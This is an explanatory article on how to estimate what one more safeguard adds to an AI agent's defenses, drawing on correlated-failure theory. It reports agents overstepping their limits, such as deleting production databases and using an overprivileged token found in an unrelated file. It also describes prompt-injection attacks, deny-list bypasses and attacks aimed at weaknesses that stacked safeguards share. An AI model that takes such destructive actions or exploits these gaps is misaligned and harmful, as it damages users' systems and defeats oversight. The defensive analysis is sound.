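# Estimating the marginal value of one more safeguard in AI agent systems

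## What one more safeguard adds, and what has to be estimated

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions on a user's behalf, such as running commands, editing files, sending email or browsing the web. Some of these actions can do damage, so developers add safeguards, which are components meant to stop harmful inputs, outputs or actions. The safeguards that run together around one agent form its stack. The marginal value of one more safeguard is the additional harm the stack prevents with it, minus the added costs.

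Suppose a software team runs a coding agent behind two safeguards. A deny list blocks certain commands, such as one that erases a disk. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into harmful and harmless, reads the remaining commands before they run. A vendor offers a second classifier, advertised as catching 95% of attacks, and the team has to decide whether to install it.

The advertised figure describes how the classifier performs alone on the attacks the vendor tried. In the team's system, the deny list and the first classifier already stop many such attacks, and stopping them a second time prevents no further harm. The figure also leaves out damage the agent does by mistake when nobody is attacking. It doesn't measure how many harmless commands the classifier would block or how much damage a successful attack would do to this team. The same product could therefore be very valuable to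 one team and leave another worse off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general complaint about layered defenses that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth."

### How agents come to do harm

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a hybrid of AI model and conventional software, with a memory, a set of tools and an environment on which the tools act. In a prompt injection attack, somebody plants instructions in material the agent reads from that environment, such as a web page, an email or the description of a tool, and the model may follow them against its user's wishes. For example, a coding agent that looks up an error message on a web page with planted instructions might send the team's passwords to a stranger. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses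 in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) attributes the weakness to a reversal of trust, in which most agents treat what their tools return as highly trustworthy even though text from the environment should rank below the user's instructions.

Other harm happens without an attacker. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) recount three well-known cases in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's production (live) database during a declared freeze on changes. In February 2026 an agent moving DataTalks.Club's infrastructure relied on an out-of-date record of what existed and ran a command that destroys servers, deleting the production database and its automated snapshots. Two months later an agent at PocketOS ran into a login problem during a test task. In an unrelated file, it found an access token with far too many permissions and used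 it to delete the storage volume that held both the production database and its backups. In all three cases the agent had instructions that failed to stop it.

### Where the safeguards sit

Every action an agent takes follows roughly the same path. Material enters the model's context, the model proposes an action, something decides whether it may go ahead, and the action takes effect. A builder can put a safeguard at any of these points.

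An input filter scans what the agent is about to read. An output classifier scores the text or commands the model produces. Deny lists and allow lists also check the model's output, by matching it against fixed patterns. A deny list blocks the commands, destinations or patterns on it and permits everything else, whereas an allow list permits only what is on it. A model judge is a language model that reads a proposed action and returns a verdict, and it can compare the action with what the user asked for. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a page of product documentation, gives the example of a user who asks about the weather and an agent that responds by calling a function to wire money. The judge flags the mismatch if its confidence exceeds a threshold that the operator sets. With human approval, a person reviews the proposed action. The last safeguard on the path is a sandbox, a closed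 environment with restricted files, network access and credentials. It limits the damage an action can do but does not judge the action.

These categories blur in real products. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the stack around the company's coding agent, and what it calls a classifier is, in the terms above, a model judge. Read-only tools skip the judge because they are on an allow list, and edits inside the project folder skip it because version control makes them easy to review. The judge checks everything else, first giving a quick yes or no and then reasoning at length only about the actions it flagged. A separate probe scans what the tools return and attaches a warning to anything that looks like an injection. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and calls in the human. Users can also choose a sandbox. The developer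 Simon Willison reported in 2026 that auto mode had become the default on three of Anthropic's paid plans.

A safeguard's position affects how much it adds because position determines what the safeguard can read. Chu offers a proof that a control which reads only one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack whose payload lies entirely in another. The result follows almost directly from its premises, and real attacks rarely stay within one layer, because an injection must eventually produce an action to achieve anything. Anthropic designed its judge around this. The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the web pages or files the agent has read. If a file tells the agent to post its secret settings to an outside address, the judge can still block the post. A second input filter would read the same file as the first.

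### Counting what a safeguard catches

The table below uses invented counts for 10,000 actions that the team's agent might propose. It assumes someone has checked each one and knows which were harmful.

| Verdicts | Harmful actions | Benign actions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Existing stack stops it, new classifier would too | 89 | 20 |
| Existing stack stops it, new classifier would not | 1 | 30 |
| Existing stack lets it through, new classifier stops it | 6 | 99 |
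| Both let it through | 4 | 9,751 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 1%. A miss is a harmful case that a safeguard lets through, and a false positive is a benign input or action that it blocks or flags. Alone, the new classifier stops 95 of the 100 harmful actions (89 plus 6), so its solo catch rate, the advertised number, is 95%. The existing stack misses 10 harmful actions, and the new classifier stops 6 of them. Its conditional catch rate, the share of the existing stack's misses that it stops, is therefore 60%. The other 4 harmful actions get past both, so the joint miss rate is 4%. A classifier with the same solo rate could have a different conditional rate, depending on how much its misses overlap with the existing stack's.

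In the right-hand column, the new classifier would block 119 benign actions, but the existing stack already blocks 20 of those, so the addition is 99. The team would therefore stop six more harmful actions and block 99 more benign ones. Benign actions outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a sound classifier with a small error rate on benign actions will block many of them.

Google ran into the same problem when it searched a public archive of billions of web pages for planted instructions. It published the results in April 2026. A simple pattern search turned up mostly harmless text, much of it research papers and security articles about prompt injection, so Google had to pass the results through a language model and then human reviewers.

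### The quantity to estimate

Whether six for 99 is a good exchange depends on what each is worth. The following formula puts the two sides into one unit, usually money per year:

V = H·q·c·L − B·f·k − R − S

- V is the marginal value of the new safeguard over a year.
- H is the number of harmful attempts a year, counting an agent's own dangerous mistakes as attempts.
- q is the share of those attempts that the existing stack misses.
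- c is the conditional catch rate of the new safeguard.
- L is the average loss when a harmful attempt succeeds.
- B is the number of benign actions a year.
- f is the added false positive rate, the share of benign actions that the new safeguard blocks and the existing stack would have let through.
- k is the cost of each such block.
- R is the yearly cost of running the safeguard, including computing, licenses and upkeep.
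- S is the net cost of its side effects on people and on the other safeguards.

The first product, H·q·c·L, is the loss that the new safeguard prevents. Of H attempts, H·q get past the existing defenses, and the new safeguard stops H·q·c of them, saving an average of L each. The model's own resistance belongs in q, because removing a planted instruction that the agent would have ignored anyway should not be counted as a benefit. L must be the average loss among the attempts that the new safeguard would catch. If a classifier stops clumsy attacks that do little damage but misses the ones that empty a database, the average loss over all attacks would overstate its value.

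Public records are only a rough guide to H, partly because they mix incidents that happened with ones that could happen. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records, codes the two separately. The Replit deletion counts as realized harm. A crafted email that could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data counts as a demonstration, because no one documented harm to a customer. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but a team cannot use it to estimate a yearly frequency.

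L depends heavily on what can be undone. In all three database cases that Kaya and colleagues describe, the owners got their data back through a rollback or from copies the agent could not reach, so they lost only time and service. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and file systems, and 40% of the reports that made recoverability clear involved wholly or partly permanent damage. People are probably more likely to report a permanent loss than one they quickly reversed, so the true share may well be lower. A team that improves its backups lowers L, which also lowers the value of adding another classifier against deletion.

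The cost term k depends on the safeguard's design. When Anthropic's judge refuses an action, it returns the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way, so a false positive adds about one retry. A block is far more disruptive when the safeguard halts work until a person answers. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of defenses for agents' memories, isolated what a defense adds to such costs by changing only the defense and keeping the model, the memory system and the questions the same.

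S is the term teams are most likely to leave out. In the same study, researchers also stacked four defenses, and in an early version the wrapping cut one of them off from the memory it was supposed to sort, so it failed on every question. The researchers noticed because the program crashed, but they might have mistaken a silent failure for a valid result. Kim and colleagues warn of a similar interaction, in which a text-cleaning filter removes safety instructions that a later safeguard needs. They also note that frequent approval requests tire people, who may then approve risky actions blindly.

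A stack of safeguards can even be harmful overall. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents that operate safety-critical control rooms, compared results with a full set of guardrails on and off. In one configuration, the guardrails cut attack success by 16.7 percentage points when the agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini but raised it by 9.8 points when they ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper suggests that the guardrails respond to structured requests and that Haiku wrote more of its harmful turns as loose prose. That could explain why the guardrails had no effect, but not why attacks succeeded more often, though some of the increase may be chance.

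### Accidents, unsophisticated attacks and adaptive attackers

A single estimate of H·q·c·L would mix threats that behave very differently. It is better to estimate the product separately for accidents, unsophisticated attacks and adaptive attackers, add the results, and subtract the costs once.

Accidents make up most of the harm on public record. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, studied 199 agent incidents, of which 72 had caused harm outside a laboratory or test. Of those 72, 62 involved no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products were prompt injection. The public record may overstate the share of accidents, because a deleted database is hard to overlook, while stolen data may never reach a news report. News reports can also attribute harm to an agent when the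 cause is disputed. In one case, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation attributed the deletion to human error. Even so, accidents would still outnumber prompt injections unless a great many thefts had gone unnoticed.

If the coding agent's second classifier looks for planted instructions, its conditional catch rate on accidents is close to zero, because an accident contains none. Even a safeguard that checks the agent's actions may do better on one threat than on another. Anthropic's judge missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, but 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted. The second sample is small, with only about nine misses.

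Unsophisticated attacks are mostly fixed text that someone plants for any agent to find. Google found pranks, attempts to promote a business and a small number of attempts at theft or destruction, including commands to delete all of a user's files, which it thought unlikely to succeed. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, so H is probably rising, but it is uncertain because the archive leaves out most social media. A new classifier may score highly against this material, but the model and the existing stack are likely to handle much of it already. If they do, q is small and the classifier has little left to catch.

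An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the safeguards, so c is no longer a fixed property of the product. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that two defenses with attack success rates as low as 1% on fixed tests let through more than 95% of adaptive attacks. The developer Willison (2025) concludes that in application security "99% is a failing grade", since an attacker will find the remaining gap. His argument is persuasive when attempts take little effort and one success is enough. It is less persuasive when each attempt uses up the attacker's resources or risks exposure. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found no model fully robust, but the strongest resisted better when attackers had fewer tries. A model that pursued its own goals might also be an adaptive attacker, since it could take the safeguards into account. Anthropic lists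 that threat but wrote that it did not see it in practice.

When attackers adapt and try again, the team should also count campaigns rather than attempts. If an attacker fails on Monday and succeeds with a reworded attack on Tuesday, Monday's block only delayed the loss, so counting L as saved for every blocked attempt overstates the safeguard's value. For these attackers, H should be the number of campaigns a year, and c should be the share of those campaigns that would have beaten the existing stack but that the new safeguard stops for good.

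## Why a safeguard's own catch rate does not show what it adds

The usual argument for layering safeguards multiplies their miss rates. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, the pair should miss 1%, and a third of the same quality should bring that down to 0.1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, report that the security literature on language models consistently recommends stacking, sometimes on the explicit ground that different defenses probably make uncorrelated mistakes. They found no earlier work that had tested this assumption for any pair of safeguards.

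Multiplying the miss rates is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that a harmful action that gets past one safeguard is no more likely than any other to get past the next. The invented counts for the software team don't meet this condition. The existing stack missed 10 of 100 harmful actions and the new classifier missed 5, so multiplication predicts that an average of 0.5 actions would get past both, but in the table four did. The classifier missed 5% of all the harmful actions but 40% of those the stack had missed.

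### The joint miss rate of two safeguards

Let p1 be the miss rate of the existing safeguard and p2 the miss rate of the new one, with both judging the same inputs. The share of attacks that both miss is exactly

joint miss rate = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two safeguards' misses. It is zero when the misses are independent, positive when the safeguards tend to miss the same attacks, and negative when they tend to miss different ones. The product p1·p2 is the joint miss rate under the multiplication argument. The remaining term is the covariance, the amount by which the actual joint miss rate is above or below that product. The formula follows from the definition of correlation as the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, since a yes-or-no event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

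The new safeguard lowers the miss rate by

gain = p1·(1 − P(new misses | existing misses))

where the vertical bar means "given that". The part in parentheses is the conditional catch rate, the c in the formula for marginal value.

Suppose both safeguards miss 10% and ρ is 0.43, the median that Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured between pairs of model judges. The square root is 0.09, and 0.43 times 0.09 is 0.0387. Adding the 0.01 from multiplying the two miss rates gives a joint miss rate of about 4.9%. The new safeguard removes 5.1 percentage points, compared with 9 if their misses were independent. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations with the same miss rates.

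| Correlation ρ | Attacks that both miss | Percentage points removed | Conditional catch rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.11 | 0% | 10 | 100% |
| 0 | 1% | 9 | 90% |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 5.1 | 51% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 1.8 | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 0% |

At full overlap (ρ = 1), the new safeguard misses exactly the attacks the existing one misses, so it adds nothing, like a second copy of the same filter. The correlation cannot go below about −0.11, because at that point no attack gets past both safeguards. When misses are rare, a slight tendency to miss different attacks is enough for the two safeguards together to stop every attack.

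Correlation shrinks the gain from a new safeguard, but if both safeguards have the same miss rate and ρ is below 1, the new one still stops some attempts that the existing one misses. In the worked example, a team that faces 1,000 attempts a year would stop 51 more of them, which may well justify the cost. Multiplying the two miss rates overstates this gain by a factor of less than two, but it is further off on the attacks that still get through, predicting 1% when the true figure is almost five times as high. This second error is proportionally larger for better safeguards. If each misses only 1% and ρ is still 0.43, the pair misses 0.44%, about 44 times the predicted 0.01%.

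A safeguard's solo catch rate can therefore only set limits on what it adds. The team's classifier misses 5 actions in 100 and the stack misses 10. Even if all five of the classifier's misses are among the stack's ten, the classifier catches the other five, so its conditional catch rate is at least 50%. A classifier with an advertised catch rate of 90% could add nothing, because the ten actions it misses could be the same ten the stack misses.

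The correlation can mislead too because, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, it cannot reach 1 unless the two miss rates are equal. If the existing safeguard misses 10% and a new one misses 30%, including all of that 10%, the new one adds nothing even though ρ is only 0.51. The conditional catch rate is easier to interpret. They also note that the identity assumes both safeguards receive the same input. It does not apply directly when a safeguard rewrites a prompt before passing it on, or when an attacker prepares a different prompt for each safeguard.

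### What happened when programmers worked independently

Engineers faced this problem decades ago in software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. In N-version programming, an idea from 1978, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them side by side and takes the majority's answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program, now that language models have made them cheap to write. The method's original appeal depended on the assumption that independently written programs would fail independently.

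*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of that assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to count as finished. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

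Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, about ten times as many, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. The common faults appeared in programs from both universities, so the students' similar training at one university does not explain the coincidences.

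About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, a program could test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first program also failed in all 37 of those cases, so it would have been useless as a backup for the second against this mistake.

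Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the application they had tested and did not argue that N-version programming never works. Some of its proponents still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that in the same experiment, groups of three programs deciding by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some single programs were more reliable than some of the groups. The experiment gives no estimate of ρ for safeguards around an AI agent, but it shows that developing programs separately is not enough to justify multiplying their failure probabilities.

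### Difficult cases and shared parts

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. They gave each input x a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two independently chosen programs both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

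P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying the failure rates gives the squared mean. The variance is never negative, and failures are independent only when it is zero. That requires every input to be equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks, 900 ordinary and 100 hard. Each of two safeguards misses one in 30 of the ordinary attacks and 70% of the hard ones, so each misses 30 ordinary attacks and 70 hard ones, or 10% overall. Suppose that on any particular attack, whether one safeguard misses does not affect whether the other does. On average, both will miss one ordinary attack and 49 hard ones. Their joint miss rate is therefore 5%, about the same as in the worked example, even though they share no code, data or model.

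Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they assumed a plausible distribution. Under that distribution, a majority-vote system needed 17 programs to get below one failure in a billion, whereas it would have needed only five if the programs failed independently.

Safeguards can overlap more when they share training data or an underlying model. Classifiers trained on the same collection of known attacks are likely to have the same gaps, and two judges built on one model may both accept the same false excuse. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe how safeguards can also depend on the model they protect. Most of the seven they tested worked through that model, for example by reading its internal activity or querying it several times. A prompt that pushes the model away from its normal refusals could therefore get past several of these safeguards at once.

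Difficulty nevertheless accounted for most of the correlation they found. They ran attacks against each safeguard and against the unprotected model, which showed how hard it was to get each harmful request answered. Adjusting for this difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation among six of the safeguards. However, the attacker used different prompts against each safeguard, so the 71% figure describes which harmful requests were vulnerable. It could be different for misses on identical prompts.

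### How attackers exploit a common weakness

Attackers can also look for whatever the safeguards have in common. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) uses the 13 root servers of the internet's domain name system to show that the value of redundancy depends on the threat. Floods and fires at different sites are close to independent, so they are very unlikely to disable all 13 servers. Physically attacking every site would take nearly 13 times the effort of attacking one. But if all the servers had the same software defect, an attacker who used it to break into one could break into the other 12 with little extra work.

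This is why a correlation measured on a fixed set of attacks may not last. In the example of the 1,000 attacks, the joint miss rate is 5% only because a tenth of the attacks are hard. An attacker who discovers which kind is hard can send only that kind, and 49% will then get past both safeguards, even though neither has changed. The rate could rise above 49% if the attacker also writes new attacks against the two safeguards together.

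Deliberate differences between safeguards make it harder to infer what one adds from its own catch rate. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the Eckhardt–Lee model to programs developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, so the variance in the formula becomes the covariance between the two functions, which can be negative because inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for the other.

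If the two safeguards keep their miss rates but a different hundred attacks are hard for each, together they miss fewer than six of the 1,000, or about 0.6%. That is below the 1% predicted by multiplying their miss rates. An attacker who sends only attacks that are hard for one safeguard gets about 2% of them past both, compared with 49% when the same attacks were hard for both.

Negative correlation is not a safe assumption, since Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify it for a real pair of programs. The prospects may be better for security tools. Littlewood and Strigini expected that designers could at least rank pairs of intrusion detectors, which watch computers and networks for hostile activity, by the cues each one uses. Early measurements on agents are also encouraging, since Yang found almost no correlation between the misses of a set of fixed rules and those of model judges.

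### When a weaker safeguard adds more

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the two best detectors do not necessarily make the best pair. In the software team's case, the vendor's classifier has a solo catch rate of 95% but stops only six of the ten harmful actions that the existing stack misses. Suppose a set of rules catches only 70% alone, but its misses are independent of the stack's. It would stop seven of the ten on average, one more than the classifier. When misses are independent, a safeguard's conditional catch rate equals its solo catch rate, so any independent safeguard that catches more than 60% alone would, on average, stop more of these ten actions than the classifier.

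A very narrow safeguard could add as much as the broader set of rules. For example, a rule that blocks one destructive command might stop only seven of the 100 harmful actions. Its solo catch rate of 7% would look poor in a product comparison, but it would add just as much as the broader set if the existing stack misses all seven. Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for making each added defense strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others.

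A safeguard unrelated to the existing ones still adds little if it catches few attacks. One that catches 20% of attacks would stop only two of the stack's ten misses. Littlewood and colleagues similarly warn that pairing a program with a very different but much less reliable one can give a worse result than pairing two programs built by the better method. They add that two inferior but more diverse methods can also produce a better pair than the two best methods, or than the best method used twice.

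To choose between candidates, Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring miss rates separately for each type of attack. If at least one of the two safeguards has a nearly constant miss rate within a type, and nothing else links their misses, the team can multiply their miss rates for that type. It can then weight each product by how common the type is and add the results. For the two safeguards that found the same attacks hard, this gives 0.9 × 1/30 × 1/30 for the ordinary attacks plus 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 for the hard ones, which is the correct 5%. Multiplying the overall miss rates gives 1%. A single advertised average, such as 95%, does not provide the figures for each type that this calculation needs.

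## What deny lists, rules and model judges add to one another

The software team's stack begins with a deny list, which checks the text of each command the agent proposes. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, checks deny rules first, then rules that require a person's approval, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. If the agent chains several commands, one forbidden command blocks the whole chain. The model takes no part in the check, so an attacker who controls the model still has to get past the list.

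Deny lists are weak because they match a command's text, while the harm comes from what the command does. An operating system usually offers many ways to achieve the same effect, and a list blocks only those its author foresaw. Anthropic warns that a deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" it names. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, tested 1,709 deny lists from public software projects and found that 69.0% to 98.6% of them, depending on the file operation, left open another way to do what they were meant to block. They also found that fully blocking file reading would require adding 217 commands on average. Many of those commands have everyday uses, so a complete list would also block a lot of ordinary work.

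Rules can also fail on cases they name. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) describes a flaw, since patched, that silently kept Claude Code from enforcing some deny rules.

### Allow lists and sandboxes

Unlike a deny list, an allow list blocks any command it doesn't name. If its author forgets a command the agent needs, the work stops until someone adds it. In the formula for marginal value, this kind of gap raises the added false positive rate f, rather than lowering the conditional catch rate c as a gap in a deny list does.

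Claude Code has a mode that refuses every action that would otherwise need a person's approval. It runs only the actions on an allow list the user approved in advance, plus a built-in set of harmless operations such as reading project files. Anthropic recommends this mode for automated jobs whose steps are known beforehand. A job that runs the same tests every night needs few commands, so a short allow list rarely blocks anything it needs. An agent investigating why a program is slow may need commands nobody thought of, and the same list would repeatedly block it. An allow list can also be too loose, since one entry for a general-purpose programming language permits nearly anything written in that language.

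A sandbox's limits hold however the agent phrases a command, but they too can block legitimate work. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability and many tasks need network access. According to Anthropic, one of Claude Code's sandbox settings sends commands that cannot run inside the sandbox back to the ordinary permission checks, so a team using this setting still depends on its other safeguards for those commands. A sandbox also cannot protect what the agent needs to change. Claude Code's sandboxed commands can still delete the folder the agent is working in, so the team also needs a backup of that folder.

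### Where a short deny list is worth having

A short deny list works best against accidents, because an agent that makes a mistake is not trying to get around the list and will usually write a destructive command in its most common form. Claude Code has such a check built in for commands that would delete the root of the file system, the user's home folder or the current project. No allow rule can approve a deletion that the check recognizes. When the agent works on its own in a terminal, the program prompts the user and refuses the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes. Anthropic cautions that the check can miss some commands and does not replace a sandbox.

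Such a list can pay for itself even if it almost never blocks a command. Suppose the team estimates a 5% chance per year of an accidental deletion that gets past its other safeguards and causes a $40,000 loss, and expects a few rules to catch 80% of these accidents. The rules then prevent an expected loss of $1,600 a year. They cost little to maintain, and they block very little useful work because the agent has almost no legitimate reason to run the commands. As the list grows to cover commands that agents use every day, it blocks more useful work, which offsets more of the savings.

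Rules have to cover the right commands. A rule against the command that destroys servers might have saved the DataTalks.Club database. A rule against deleting local files would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted a remote storage volume. Anthropic's internal log of agents' mistakes includes the deletion of remote branches of a code repository, which a rule could recognize from the command. In another case from the log, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A rule that matched this upload would probably match many harmless ones too, because agents upload files all the time.

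*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) builds on this difference. A threat is lexical if a fixed piece of text identifies it, and semantic if a harmful action differs from a harmless one only in its destination, content or purpose. To see whether more rules would help with semantic threats, Yang added rules for cloud services and tested them on 189 actions from a domain that the original rules did not target. The share of correct verdicts rose from 48% to 56%. It stayed at 29% for databases, 59% for monitoring and 50% for software packages, three categories where intent matters most. A model judge scored 86%, 78% and 80% on them, respectively.

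The experiment shows that one set of rules failed to recognize semantic threats, which Yang treats as proof that no rules can. There is also a logical argument for that conclusion, since no pattern can tell a harmful command from an identical harmless one. But the argument applies equally to a judge that reads only the command. The judge's advantage in the test must therefore have come from commands that contained a clue, such as an odd destination, that the rules could not interpret. To tell identical commands apart, a judge also needs the user's request, which Anthropic's judge receives.

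### How many layers a stack is worth

If rules and judges are good at different things, their misses should overlap less than those of two judges. Yang tested this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October 2026), using 1,119 labeled actions. Of these, 560 should have been blocked, 379 were harmless and 180 deserved only a warning. The rule layer was 174 text patterns from Yang's own AgentTrust software. The four judges were general-purpose chat models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and one version each of Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Each safeguard could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it for human review.

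Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. The rule layer missed 13.4%. If its misses were independent of those of one of these judges, both would have missed 1.4% of the actions, close to the 1.3%, or seven actions, that both did miss.

Yang converts such results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers":

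n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the safeguards' miss rates, which for two safeguards is √(p1·p2). A stack of n independent layers that each miss a share g of attacks would together miss gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to the measured joint miss rate and solving for n gives the formula. For the two judges, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052, so n is about 1.3. For the rule layer and the judge, n is about 2.1, slightly more than two because they missed fewer actions together than independent layers with the same miss rates would.

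These examples count an action sent to human review as caught. When such actions are counted as missed, every pair of judges was worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and all four judges together were worth only 1.65. The rule layer with any one judge was worth 1.9 to 2.1. Using a judge from another company made little difference. Pairing a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, with each of the other four gave pairs worth about 1.3 layers.

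Yang could not establish why the judges' misses overlap so much. Difficult cases could explain between 32% and 62% of the extra joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and scored reviews. The study did not test specialized classifiers like the one the software team is considering. Such a classifier may or may not share fewer misses with a chat model than another chat model would.

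The number of layers measures how little the safeguards' misses overlap. Two independent safeguards that each miss half of all attacks count as two layers but let through a quarter of the attacks, while two identical safeguards that each miss 1% count as one layer and let through only 1%. To know how well the stack works, a team also needs the joint miss rate.

Unequal miss rates cause a further problem. If one safeguard misses everything the other misses and more besides, it adds nothing, but n comes out above 1 because the weaker safeguard raises g. Yang therefore reports the value that n would take at full overlap:

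n at full overlap = ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g)

For the rule layer with one judge, a useless addition would have scored between 1.01 and 1.09 layers under strict scoring, so a result near 2 is informative. For a crude blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 86% of the harmful actions, a useless addition would have scored between 1.83 and 1.88. The blocklist and a judge scored 1.91 to 1.97, only slightly above that range, so their result is weak evidence that they are nearly independent.

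### What each addition caught

To measure what a safeguard adds, Yang started with stacks of three judges and counted the harmful actions that all three missed and the added safeguard caught. The table sums the results for all four ways of choosing three judges out of four, so the same action can count more than once.

| Added to three judges | Solo miss rate, strict | Extra catches, review counted as missed | Extra catches, review counted as caught |
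|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 | 31 |
| Rule layer with cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 | 31 |
| Fourth judge (average solo rate) | 13.3% | 22 | 21 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 | 2 |

Under strict scoring, the rule layer and the average judge had almost the same solo miss rate, but the rule layer caught about four times as many of the actions that three judges had missed. In a starting stack of the three Anthropic judges, 32 actions got past all three. GPT-5.5 caught 13 of these, a conditional catch rate of 41%, although its solo catch rate was 90%. The rule layer caught 28, or 88%, despite a lower solo catch rate of 86%. Its conditional and solo rates were nearly the same, as expected when misses are close to independent.

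The cloud rules reduced the rule layer's miss rate when used alone by a fifth, but added no protection to the full stack. Nearly all the actions they newly caught came from the unfamiliar domain, and all four judges had already caught every one of those. The improved rule layer would have looked better than the original in a product comparison, yet a team with three judges would have gained no protection by switching. A team with no judge would have benefited, because nothing else would have stopped those actions. Yang cautions that this was one set of rules, and that better rules need not always duplicate what judges catch.

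The 50-pattern blocklist had by far the worst solo score but still caught nine actions that three judges had missed. This does not make it a better addition than the cloud rules, which were tested on top of the three judges and 174 existing rules, while the blocklist was tested on top of the judges alone. The existing rules might already catch some or all of those nine actions.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that a safeguard in a stack can contribute very little. When they ran the same adversarial prompts through their seven safeguards, four passed on the unprotected model's answer almost every time. They noticed this only because they had also scored the unprotected model. Like Yang, they recommend measuring the assembled stack.

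### When a judge sends the decision to a person

The rule layer's advantage over a fourth judge shrinks from 86 against 22 to 31 against 21 between two of the table's columns, which differ only in how they count reviews. Most of the difference comes from GPT-5.5, which sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to human review. The rule layer sent three, and the other judges each sent between two and 17.

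If a review counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed only 1.4% of the harmful actions and was easily the most accurate judge. If it counts as a miss, the figure was 9.8%, about the same as Opus. Yang lists four other conclusions that changed with the scoring:

- The correlation between GPT-5.5's misses and those of the other judges was 0.15 to 0.25 when reviews counted as catches, the weakest of any judge. Under strict scoring it was at least 0.33, in line with the rest.
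- In 12 comparisons between a stack of rules plus a judge and a stack of two judges, the rules had a statistically significant advantage in six when reviews counted as catches and in all 12 when they did not.
- GPT-5.5 appeared to catch 21 of the actions that the three Anthropic judges had missed, but it blocked only 13 of them and sent the other eight to a person.
- Pairs that mixed the two companies' judges seemed to be worth more layers than pairs from Anthropic alone. Strict scoring cut that advantage roughly in half.

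Yang describes all five changes as reversals, which is too strong for some of them. For example, the mixed pairs kept part of their advantage, and GPT-5.5 still added 13 catches. But in all five, counting reviews as catches favored the judge that asked for the most reviews.

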